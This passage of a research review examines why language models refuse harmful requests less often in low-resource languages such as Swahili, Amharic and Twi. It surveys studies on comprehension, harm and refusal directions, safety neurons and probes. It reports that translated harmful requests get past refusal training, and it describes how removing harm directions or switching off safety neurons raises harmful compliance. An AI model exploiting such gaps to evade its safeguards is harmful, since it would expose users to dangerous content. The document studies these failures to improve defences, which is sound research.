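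Many answers in non-dominant languages still address the request. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests that native speakers translated from English. It gave unsafe answers to 56% of them in Swahili and 4% in English. The judge, GPT-4o, was told to call a reply unsafe only if it contained unsafe content or directly answered the request, so irrelevant replies shouldn't count. GPT-4o was right about only 80% of a small sample of Swahili replies, but errors at that rate couldn't produce a gap this large. Qwen probably understood many of the Swahili requests that it answered.

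Nawal and colleagues examined the same question for individual requests by separately asking each model to state the aim of each one. They left out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When small models understood a request in a lower-resource language, 71.0% of their replies after opening the page were harmful, close to the 67.9% for the same requests in English. When they didn't understand it, their replies were harmful less often than in English (53.7% compared with 63.8%).

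Over half of the replies to misunderstood requests were harmful, probably because a model could summarise the harmful material on the English pages without knowing what the user had asked. A harmful answer in this test is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it would be if the model had only the request.

The larger models provide the strongest evidence against the comprehension explanation. The two larger open models and four commercial ones correctly stated the aim of 60.1% to 94.7% of requests in the lower-resource languages. Yet among requests for which each model had also opened the page in English, the commercial models' harmful replies rose from 45.2% in English to between 66.0% and 83.9% in the other six languages, including Chinese and Hindi, which have far more training text than Igbo or Lao. Native speakers did not check the automatic judge in the four lower-resource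 languages, but they did in Chinese and Hindi, where harm also rose.

A model may be able to state the aim of a request when asked, yet not use that knowledge when answering. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) changed how harmful requests were written but not their language. Ten open models replied off topic more than half the time. Among the models and requests that allowed a fair test, the models could usually pick the right meaning from four options, but they refused only 18.0% of the requests whose meaning they had identified. Specific harmful content appeared in about 1% of all replies. The study didn't cover low-resource languages, but if a similar problem occurs there, comprehension tests would overestimate how much a model understands while it is answering.

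### Where poor comprehension is enough

Poor comprehension could explain most of the gap for small models in languages they can barely process. The clearest cases are Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic and Yoruba and Llama 3.1 8B in Amharic, where the models refused harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rates. The small models also gave many unusable replies in Igbo, which fits this explanation.

Misunderstanding does not fully explain the failures in Swahili. Gemma 2 9B understands Swahili well enough to refuse most harmful requests, and Qwen2.5-7B gives too many on-target harmful answers for misunderstanding to be the main problem. Misunderstanding also does not fully explain the failures of the commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested, at least in the languages where the models could state the aim of most requests.

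Misunderstanding the request is a less plausible explanation for failures in newer models. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested 121 models on 135 questions about Swahili. Gemma 3 12B answered 39.3% correctly, its successor Gemma 4 12B answered 65.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 97.8%.

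## Does the request reach the same internal concept of harm as in English?

Models represent harm in well-resourced languages, such as German, Thai and Hindi, in nearly the same way as in English. The evidence conflicts for languages with very little training text. Oppong and colleagues found almost no trace of the English pattern in four African languages, which would mean that harmful requests don't reach the concept that safety training tied to refusal. But they compared poorly matched prompts, and other teams found much more of the English pattern in two of the same languages. A failure to reach that concept is a plausible cause of the refusal gap in a language like Twi, but the evidence for it is still weak.

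### A shared space for meaning

A language model has to learn from text that the English word "rain" and the Swahili word "mvua" mean the same thing, because nothing in its design links them. It could in principle learn each language separately. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) summarises research by Wendler and colleagues (2024) and Dumas and colleagues (2025), who found that the middle layers of language models partly separate a text's meaning from its language.

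One way to test this is to compare which sentences the model represents similarly in each language. For an English sentence about rain, for example, researchers can list the five other English sentences whose hidden states are closest to it, then do the same with the French translations. If the two lists contain translations of the same sentences, the model arranges meanings similarly in both languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) used this test on Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for many languages, and found that the match between English and the other languages was highest in the middle layers.

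A probe can also test how much information a hidden state contains about the text's language. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an open model made for English and the major Indian languages. Their probe identified which of six languages a text was in with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, close to the output. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. Some information about the language therefore remains in the middle layers, but much less than near either end.

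Kompella and Mahajan also converted middle-layer states into word probabilities, as if the states came from the model's final layer. When Sarvam-30B replied in Indian languages, English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" appeared by layer 9. The model also wrote its visible reasoning mostly in English.

Yang and colleagues give a precise definition of the layer where meaning matters most, which they call the semantic bottleneck. They use the silhouette score, which measures how well a set of points falls into given groups. For each point, let a be its average distance from the rest of its own group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. Its score is then

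s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, while a negative score means that points tend to lie closer to another group than to their own. Yang and colleagues translate a set of requests into several languages and calculate the average score at each layer twice, once with the hidden states grouped by request and once with them grouped by language. The semantic bottleneck is the layer where the request score exceeds the language score by the largest margin.

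Suppose two requests are each written in English and Swahili. At some layer, the states for the two versions of each request are 1 unit apart, and every other pair of states is 4 units apart. Grouped by request, each state has a = 1 and b = 4, so the score is 0.75. Grouped by language, each state has a = 4 and b = 2.5, the average of 1 and 4, so the score is −0.375. The difference between the scores is 1.125, and the bottleneck is the layer where this difference is largest.

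Llama 3.1 8B groups text by meaning most strongly in its middle layers and by language most strongly in its early and late layers. Yang and colleagues saw similar patterns in other models. The return to grouping by language in the late layers makes sense because the model has to reply in a particular language.

Every model has a semantic bottleneck by this definition, since some layer must have the largest difference. The score is also an average over all the languages, so it may still be high if nine languages cluster by meaning and a tenth doesn't. A clear bottleneck therefore doesn't guarantee that a rare language shares the space.

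### Do low-resource languages share it?

A language could join the shared space late in training or not at all. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) tracked this process in EuroLLM, a multilingual model, and found that shared concept spaces formed early and then stayed fairly stable. How well a language aligned with the space depended on its similarity to other languages and on the mix of training data. Both factors could well put Amharic and Twi at a disadvantage in a model trained mainly on English.

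Even a modest amount of text may contain enough information for a model to arrange meanings as an English model does. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned only one language. It tested whether an English model and, for example, an Amharic model represented the same pairs of sentences as similar. The score it used, CKA, is 1 when the two models' patterns of similarity match exactly. For Swahili, Amharic, Tagalog and Northern Uzbek, correctly paired translations scored 0.39 to 0.58 higher than shuffled ones, about the same advantage as for high-resource languages. The match also improved steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

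These were separate models, though, so their hidden states didn't share a space. Two spaces can have the same structure but different orientations. Within a single model, the orientation also has to match across languages, because a harm direction learned from English is useful in Amharic only if it points the same way there.

*Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) tested whether a concept unrelated to harm has a similar direction across languages. It compared the direction that separates African from Western topics in a Gemma model, measuring the angle between the English direction and those of eleven other languages. Most of the African languages were furthest from English at layer 24, and Amharic was still relatively far from it at the final layer. But the African languages didn't form a consistently separate group from the comparison languages. On one measure of overall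 similarity to English, Danish scored 0.79 and Quechua, an indigenous language of South America, scored 0.50. The study couldn't separate the effect of scarce training text from the effects of tokenization and poor translation.

High similarity between translations can also be misleading. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found that in models trained on Finnish and English, all the hidden states seemed to be clustered in a small region, which makes unrelated sentences look alike as well as translations. The silhouette score avoids this problem because it doesn't change when every distance shrinks by the same factor. Harm directions are also less affected, because subtracting the average for harmless prompts removes whatever all the prompts have in common.

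### Harm directions in better-resourced languages

Wang and colleagues calculated a harm direction separately for each language in PolyRefuse and compared the directions by cosine, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that are opposite. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, the directions were nearly parallel across languages at the layers where refusal was easiest to influence. The similarity peaked around layer 12 in Llama, layers 15–19 in Qwen and layers 19–23 in Gemma. Wang and colleagues show the cosines as heatmaps and don't give an average.

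They also tested the English direction in other languages. Adding it to Gemma's hidden states reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Removing it raised compliance in Yoruba to 87%. So when Gemma does refuse in Yoruba, it seems to use much the same mechanism as in English.

Yoruba was still the exception, as a direction calculated from Yoruba prompts had little effect on refusals in most other languages. Directions from German, Chinese or Thai prompts affected refusals in almost every language. Wang and colleagues conclude that the direction is universal only across "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses reliably. It remains unclear how far this finding applies to the languages with the largest refusal gaps.

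Their method may also make the directions look more alike than they are. Before averaging, they discarded harmful prompts with a negative refusal score, which means the model gave less probability to typical refusal openings than to everything else. In a language where the model often fails to refuse, the direction then comes mostly from the prompts it does refuse. If half the harmful Yoruba requests never reached the English concept of harm, this filter would tend to remove them.

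Wang and colleagues also took their hidden states from the formatting tokens after the instruction, and these states may already reflect the decision to refuse. Parallel directions at those tokens could mean that the model is about to refuse in each language, having reached that decision through different computations.

Kompella and Mahajan's results make this less likely for the Indian languages in their study. They built a harm direction for each language from 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, and measured it separately from the direction associated with refusing. At layer 11, the harm directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the English direction and 0.95 with one another. The harm direction was almost at right angles to the refusal direction, so shared refusals can't explain the match.

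But the gap between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. The model recognised the same kind of harm in each language, but less strongly in the Indian ones, as the weak-signal explanation predicts. Sarvam-30B is a favourable case because its developers built it for these languages, so its results may not carry over to a general-purpose model reading Hausa.

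### Four African languages

Oppong and colleagues tested languages with much less text. They took Do-Not-Answer, a set of English requests that a model should decline, and translated it into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with Google Translate. Native speakers corrected these literal translations, then wrote a second version of each with wording and references that people in their community would use. Of the four languages, Twi has the least text. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) puts it among languages with under 100 million characters in MADLAD, a large collection of web text, while English has more than 200 billion.

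They ran the prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, a small open model from France. At layer 16, they took the hidden state of the last input token and calculated two vectors for each language. Call the English vector e, the harmful English average minus the safe English average. Call the other vector t, the harmful Twi average, for example, minus the safe Twi average. The share of the English signal that Twi retains is then

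retained share = (t · e) / (e · e)

The dot product t · e equals the length of t times the length of e times the cosine of the angle between them, and e · e is the length of e squared. The formula therefore simplifies to

retained share = cosine × (length of t / length of e)

The cosine is low if the model separates harmful from harmless prompts along a different direction than in English, which suggests a mapping failure. The length ratio is low if the averages for harmful and harmless prompts are closer together than in English, which suggests a weak signal. A single percentage combines both measures, so a share of 30% could mean either a perfectly aligned signal at 30% of its English strength or a full-strength signal about 73 degrees away from the English direction.

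Oppong and colleagues published the cosines and the shares, and dividing one by the other gives the length ratios. This table shows all three for the literal translations, as cosine × length ratio = retained share:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.463 × 0.59 = 27.3% | −0.148 × 0.50 = −7.4% | −0.022 × 0.49 = −1.1% |
| Twi | 0.121 × 0.48 = 5.8% | 0.076 × 0.48 = 3.7% | 0.143 × 0.60 = 8.6% |
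| Hausa | −0.028 × 0.57 = −1.6% | −0.016 × 0.37 = −0.6% | 0.032 × 0.30 = 1.0% |
| Amharic | −0.146 × 0.51 = −7.4% | 0.073 × 0.29 = 2.1% | −0.044 × 0.28 = −1.2% |

Eleven of the twelve shares are below 10%, and six are negative. A negative share means harmful prompts scored slightly lower on the English direction than safe prompts in the same language.

Most of the loss comes from the vectors' angle rather than their length. The vectors are 28% to 60% as long as in English, so with the angle corrected, at least 28% of the signal would have survived in every case. Only for Llama in Swahili do angle and length contribute similar amounts to the loss. Correcting the angle alone would raise the surviving share of the signal from 27% to 59%, and correcting the length alone would raise it to 46%.

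The same formula gives a very different result for Sarvam-30B. The cosine is 0.90 and the length ratios are 0.59 to 0.67, so the signal in its Indian languages is about 53% to 60% of the English signal. Most of the loss is in length. If both sets of measurements are right, the models in the two studies lose the signal in different ways.

The retained shares also fit what is known about refusals, as far as the two can be compared. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, Llama's refusal selectivity was 37.8 points in Swahili and 2.8 in Amharic, while Qwen's was 13.9 and −1.0. Llama in Swahili had both the highest selectivity and by far the largest retained share. The other three retained shares are all close to zero or negative, so they can't explain why Qwen was more selective in Swahili than in Amharic.

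### The problem with the safe prompts

The harmful prompts were translations of the same English set, but the safe prompts came from different sources. Oppong and colleagues took the English ones from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from English–Twi parallel text, and the rest from versions of Aya, a multilingual set of instructions. They don't list this difference in sources among the study's limitations, but it could produce a low cosine even if the model represents harm the same way in each language.

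Suppose harm shifts a hidden state by (3, 0) in both English and Twi. The English harmful prompts also differ from the safe ones in style, perhaps because they are longer or more often questions, and this adds (0, 4). In Twi, the style difference is reversed and adds (0, −4). The total difference between harmful and safe prompts is then (3, 4) in English and (3, −4) in Twi, and both vectors have a length of 5. Their cosine is (9 − 16) / 25 = −0.28, so the retained share is −28%, even though harm has the same effect in both languages.

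The style differences in the real data are unknown and may be much smaller than in this example. Running German or Thai through the same procedure would have given some idea of how large they are. If German had also retained only 10% in Llama, the unmatched prompts would be the likely cause. German and Thai could have served as controls because Wang and colleagues had already found nearly parallel directions for them in two of the same models. Oppong and colleagues say that no suitable control exists among models of this size, because none has had safety training in African languages, but a control doesn't have to be an African language.

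The safe prompts also affect the comparison between literal and localised versions. The cosine between the vectors for these two versions ranged from 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that models encode the concepts but don't route them to the safety mechanism. However, they subtracted the same safe average from both versions. If the safe average were at (0, 0), the literal average at (10, 1) and the localised average at (10, −1), the two vectors would have a cosine of 0.98, mainly because both sets are far from the safe prompts. The cosine would be the same whether that distance came from harm, topic or sentence style.

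The two versions are also rewrites of the same request. In one published Swahili pair, they differ only in the word for "fake". The shared wording alone would likely produce a high cosine.

### Did the models understand the prompts?

Mapping failure requires the model to understand the request, but the native speakers who read the replies often found that it hadn't, which suggests a comprehension failure instead. Qwen mistook a Twi prompt for Wolof and apologised in French. Mistral answered an Amharic prompt with strings that aren't Amharic words. A version of Qwen with extra training on African languages, which Oppong and colleagues used only for some comparisons, replied to a Twi prompt with an invented Bible verse.

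Swahili is a better test because the models read it better, but one Swahili example from Oppong and colleagues is only weak support for mapping failure. Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent Swahili, and they conclude that it clearly understood the request. However, the native speaker who commented on the exchange wrote that Mistral failed to understand the literal version and had only a limited understanding of the localised one.

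Their measure of behaviour doesn't settle the question either. They calculated the probability that a model would begin its reply with one of a fixed list of refusal phrases, in English or the target language. This probability averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. Aziz and colleagues, who judged whole replies, found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili. The prompts were different, but much of the gap probably comes from refusals that began with phrases not on the list.

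### Why the studies disagree

Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel directions, while Oppong and colleagues found directions almost at right angles. They tested different languages, so both results could be correct. Yoruba was the only language in the first study with very little text available, and it fitted the pattern worst. Models may connect a language to the shared concept of harm once they have seen enough text in it, and they may not yet have seen enough Twi or Hausa.

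The choice of layer is a less convincing explanation. Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 in all three models. That is a few layers after the peak that Wang and colleagues found in Llama, but it is within the peak range for Qwen, where Swahili, Hausa and Amharic still retained about 1% or less.

The prompts probably explain much more. PolyRefuse has the same harmful and harmless prompts in every language, so any difference in style between the two sets should be similar across languages. When Aziz and colleagues used their extended version, which includes Swahili and Amharic, a harm direction taken from high-resource languages still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones far more often than chance, even in the low-resource languages where it worked worst. If the Swahili and Amharic directions were at right angles to it, the ranking should have been close to chance.

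Keeping the style difference constant can instead make a direction seem to transfer when only the style or topic does. When Balani and Panda tested an English probe with hard negatives, it still worked fairly well in Swahili but was not much better than guessing in Amharic. The models may therefore carry over a request's topic between languages, but not its intent.

### Matched prompts in 18 languages

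Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) avoided the worst of these problems in *Minionese*. They had a model write a harmless version of each of 385 harmful English prompts by replacing only the harmful phrases, and people checked that the length and sentence structure stayed the same. They translated every pair into 17 other languages and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B. In each language, they trained probes to distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones and used the probes' weights to define a harm subspace, which is spanned by a few directions instead of one. They then measured the smallest angle between each language's subspace and the English one.

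The angles were 40–65 degrees for Spanish, Chinese, German and French, and about 85–90 degrees for the lowest tier, which included Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. The angles changed little from layer to layer, so the later layers did not bring the languages closer together. At first sight, this strongly supports mapping failure in the languages with the least text.

But meaningless directions would also produce an angle near 90 degrees, because two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle. In the late layers, the probes for Yoruba and Zulu were close to guessing even when Ifebi and colleagues trained each one on its own language. A probe that can't find a difference has weights that are mostly noise, so its angle to English shows very little. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the harm representation has collapsed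 in the lowest tier, which is closer to a comprehension failure than to a concept stored in the wrong place.

The 40–65 degrees for languages like German are harder to reconcile with the nearly parallel directions that Wang and colleagues report. The difference in method alone may explain the discrepancy. With 770 prompts and thousands of numbers in each hidden state, many different weightings can separate the twins equally well, and training a probe yields only one of them. Two probes trained on separate halves of the English prompts might also differ by some angle, and that angle would be the right baseline. Averages are less sensitive to this problem, which is one reason to trust the cosines from Sarvam-30B more than the probe angles.

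Mapping failure would be clearest in a language where a probe trained on that language separates matched harmful and harmless prompts well, but the English direction doesn't. Swahili comes closest in this study. Probes in its tier worked well in all three models, yet a refusal direction fitted mainly to English hardly separated harmful from harmless Swahili prompts. Ifebi and colleagues interpret the tier's results to mean that the models have a usable harm signal, but that it is too small along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. The signal could be small in that direction because it is weak or because it points elsewhere, and we can't tell which from their Swahili results.

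### Shared neurons and separate routes

Another approach is to identify which parts of the model affect its output on harmful prompts, regardless of the direction of its hidden states. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for "safety neurons" in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, where a neuron is a single row or column in the tables of weights that move information between tokens. They switched neurons off one at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. They called a neuron a safety neuron if its effect ranked in the top 3% for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. They did this separately for English and for languages including Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali, then identified the safety neurons that each language shared with English.

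Models tended to give fewer harmful answers in languages that shared more safety neurons with English. Switching off the shared neurons raised the rate of harmful answers in other languages by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model and test, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it by less than 1.5 points. The shared neurons therefore contribute to refusals in these languages.

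Zhang and colleagues go further and describe non-English safety as relying strictly on this shared set, but their results don't support that. Switching off all of a language's safety neurons raised harmful answers by 26 to 37 points. They call this comparable to the effect of switching off only the shared ones, but it is about three times as large in Qwen and six times as large in Llama. The comparison isn't exact, because the larger figures include English and involve switching off more neurons. Still, the gap is large enough that a language could also have safety mechanisms it doesn't share with English.

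Sarvam-30B shows more clearly where the sharing stops. Each of its later layers contains 128 small sub-networks called experts, and the model sends each token through six of them. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts at each layer whose use was most closely related to whether a prompt was harmful. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18. A Qwen model with a similar design showed the same pattern. The request seems to reach a common concept of harm in the middle of the model and then take a separate route to the output in each language. If one of those routes is poorly trained, the model could recognise the harm and still answer, which is an action failure.

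Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found in *When Safety Speaks a Language* that safety and language can also become mixed in the late layers. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, they selected the five features that best predicted a harmful reply and the five that best predicted the language of the prompt, then measured how closely the two sets aligned in direction. In the late layers, the average cosine was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.08 to 0.13 in Gemma.

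Because of the overlap, changing a model's harm features could also change the language it wrote in. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the harm features for Hindi, all three models gave fewer harmful replies, but Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their output in Hindi. Gemma continued in Hindi as before. When they replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones, the share of Qwen's output in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points.

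English shared the fewest late-layer safety features with other languages in all three models, which is surprising if English is the centre of a universal concept of harm. But the features predicted whether the model's reply would be harmful, so they may reflect how it prepares an answer more than how it understands the request. In Llama and Gemma, languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, where the other studies also find the most shared meaning.

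The study covers only languages with plenty of training text, eight in all, so it can't show what happens in Yoruba or Amharic. It suggests a reason why Gemma refuses more reliably than Llama and Qwen in low-resource languages. If Gemma's safety features depend less on the language of the prompt, they may be easier to activate from a language that was rare in its training data. With only three models to compare, this could be a coincidence.

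## Is the harm registered, but too weakly to trigger refusal?

Small open models usually register harm in low-resource languages, but more weakly than in English. This probably explains many of their failures to refuse requests about plainly dangerous topics. It is less clear whether they can tell a harmful request from a harmless one with similar wording. On that harder test, a probe trained on English prompts does well in French, much worse in Swahili and Telugu, and little better than guessing in Amharic.

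### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can register harm and still comply only if recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the hidden states at the end of the user's instruction, which group by harmfulness, and a refusal direction from those at the end of the whole prompt, which group by whether the model will refuse. They reported that the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, an older Meta model, so the directions were almost at right angles.

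Adding either direction to the hidden states of a harmless request made the models refuse it. Because refusals alone couldn't show that the directions have different functions, Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

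The test is more convincing for the harmfulness direction than for the refusal direction. "No" is a typical refusal word, and adding the refusal direction produced it after both harmful and harmless requests. That direction may simply make "No" more likely, regardless of whether the model represents the request as harmful. The harmfulness direction can't be working this way, because adding it made the model answer "Certainly".

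The harmfulness signal also persists when a model stops refusing. Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests and found that the signal hardly changed. They then built a detector from the signal and tested it on persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model Meta trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) also finds that harmfulness and refusal are separable, and trains models to link them more closely.

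The separation that Zhao and colleagues reported could also explain a refusal gap between languages, though they did not study language differences. A request in Swahili might produce the same harmfulness signal as its English version, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

### Lower scores in low-resource languages

To test this, Aziz and colleagues calculated a single harm direction from the pooled hidden states of ten high-resource languages, then scored prompts in the other 13 languages on it. For each model, they used the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most (15 in Qwen2.5-7B, 20 in Gemma 2 9B and 10 in Llama 3.1 8B). Removing it there cut refusals of harmful requests in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two, so the direction is closely tied to whatever makes these models refuse.

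It also ranked prompts well in languages that weren't used to build it. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest values in low-resource languages were far above 0.5. Some languages combined a high AUROC with a low refusal rate, so a complete lack of information about harm can't explain the failures there. But in all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages, and fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse.

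Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern among individual prompts. When they plotted hidden states in two dimensions, the harmful prompts that a model had answered always lay between the harmless prompts and the harmful ones it had refused. A weak signal would produce this pattern, because a model should be most likely to answer the harmful prompts with the weakest signal. However, two-dimensional plots leave out most of a hidden state, so they are only suggestive.

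Because the scores shift, a cut-off that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English may not do so in Khmer. Aziz and colleagues found that cut-offs set on high-resource prompts often worked badly in low-resource languages, especially for Qwen and Llama. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language were often enough to find a better cut-off. The improvement didn't come from the new cut-off alone, because a random direction with a cut-off set on the same examples did worse than a classifier built from the high-resource harm directions.

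The quality of the signal varied by model. Aziz and colleagues measured it with F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of prompts it flags that are harmful. After calibration in the same language, the classifier's average F1 was 0.91 for Gemma, 0.84 for Qwen and 0.80 for Llama. A classifier that labelled everything harmful would score 0.70, because the test set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Llama's signal is therefore fairly noisy even with a well-placed cut-off.

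Aziz and colleagues measured the score at the final token, so it may partly reflect the model's decision to refuse. It can't reflect only that decision, because Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests in Amharic at nearly the same rate. A score that tracked only refusals would separate harmful from harmless requests no better than chance.

### How a lower score stops refusals

A model can keep almost all its information about harm and still stop refusing, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model gives each prompt a harm score and refuses whenever the score is above 3. The scores for harmful and harmless prompts each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In English, harmful prompts average 6 and harmless ones 0. In a low-resource language, harmful prompts average 2.5 and harmless ones −1.5.

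For bell curves of this width, the AUROC depends only on the gap between the two averages:

AUROC = Φ(gap / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √2. The gap of 6 in English gives an AUROC above 0.9999, and the gap of 4 in the low-resource language gives 0.998. The ranking is almost perfect in both languages, but the refusal rate for harmful prompts falls from 99.9% in English to 31% in the low-resource language.

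Lowering the threshold to 0.5, halfway between the two low-resource averages, raises that rate to 98%. The table shows what each threshold does to each kind of prompt, including harmless look-alikes, which are worded like harmful requests and average 1.5:

| Prompts | Average score | Refused with threshold 3 | Refused with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | 6 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
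| English, harmless | 0 | 0.1% | 31% |
| Low-resource, harmful | 2.5 | 31% | 98% |
| Low-resource, harmless | −1.5 | almost 0% | 2% |
| Low-resource, harmless look-alike | 1.5 | 7% | 84% |

The new threshold works for only one language. In English, it would make the model refuse 31% of harmless requests, so a developer would have to set a separate threshold for each language.

The average for harmful prompts fell by 3.5. Of that drop, 1.5 came from a downward shift across all prompts in the language, which also appears in the harmless average, and 2 came from a smaller gap between harmful and harmless prompts. The model would still refuse 93% of harmful prompts with only the shift and 84% with only the smaller gap, but with both it refuses 31%. Only the smaller gap means that the model registers less harm. The shift affects harmless prompts just as much, and could come from any difference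 between the languages that lies along the harm direction.

Both changes may occur in real models. Oppong and colleagues found that in Llama, Swahili prompts had negative raw scores on the English direction, even though the difference between harmful and safe Swahili prompts partly aligned with it. This suggests that Swahili text as a whole scores low in Llama. Kompella and Mahajan, by contrast, found a smaller gap between harmful and harmless prompts in Sarvam-30B when the prompts were in Indian languages.

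The gap in the example is also wider than in the real data. By the same formula, an AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to a gap of only about 1.5 standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the averages would catch 77% of the harmful prompts and wrongly refuse 23% of the harmless ones. In languages near that level, moving the threshold can correct for the shift but can't make up for the smaller gap.

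### Harmless requests that look harmful

The last row of the table illustrates Balani and Panda's objection. The AUROC for separating harmful prompts from look-alikes is only 0.76, and the threshold that restored refusals also makes the model refuse 84% of the look-alikes. Even the best compromise, a threshold of 2, makes the model refuse 69% of the harmful prompts and 31% of the look-alikes.

Aziz and colleagues would not have seen this problem, because their harmless prompts were everyday instructions on other topics. They also tested harmful prompts translated by native speakers, and their best classifier for Gemma averaged 93.3% accuracy across harmful and harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts in that test came from the same everyday instructions.

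Balani and Panda compared two sets of prompts, each with 200 harmful and 250 harmless ones. The easy set combined harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard English test set, with everyday instructions from Alpaca. The hard set came from *XSTest* (2023), which tests whether models refuse safe requests that contain alarming words. A model might misread "How to blow up a balloon", for example. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words and phrases.

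They translated both sets into nine languages and tested a probe trained only on the English prompts. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B:

| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
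| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On the easy set, the probe was nearly perfect in almost every language. On the hard set, it scored above 0.93 in the better-resourced languages, about 0.8 in Telugu and Swahili, and 0.56 or less in Amharic. For Qwen in Amharic, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may be no better than guessing.

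On the scale of the invented example, Qwen's results on the hard set correspond to a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations in French, 1.1 in Swahili and 0.2 in Amharic. Even the best threshold in Amharic would catch about 54% of harmful prompts and flag 46% of the look-alikes. If a model has no more information than this probe, resetting its threshold would mostly make it refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

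The probe for Aya probably classified the easy set by wording, length or topic rather than by information about what the user wants. It worked best on that set at layer 3 of 32, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar found almost no information in the early layers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma about whether the reply would be harmful.

Probes can misclassify harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, even within one language. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on broad sets of harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on 450 harmful-harmless pairs matched for topic and form of request. The AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. With their original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked between 69% and 99% of the matched harmless ones. The same probes rarely blocked harmless *XSTest* prompts, so *XSTest*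 is an easier test than the matched pairs. When Schwarz trained probes on labelled matched pairs instead, they could again distinguish harmful from harmless requests in all three models tested, which shows that the models had information about intent that the original probes had missed.

### Translation and tokens

Poor translation could produce the same drop. Balani and Panda used a small translation model, a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, and the languages with the largest drops may have had the worst translations. To check, they translated the hard prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters two texts share.

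Amharic had the lowest chrF, 55.5 out of 100, and the largest drop. But Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, and their drops for Qwen were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. Swahili and Mandarin also had similar chrF scores, 61.9 and 62.4, but their drops were 0.204 and 0.035. A language's resource tier still predicted the size of the drop in both models after controlling for chrF, with partial correlations of about 0.7.

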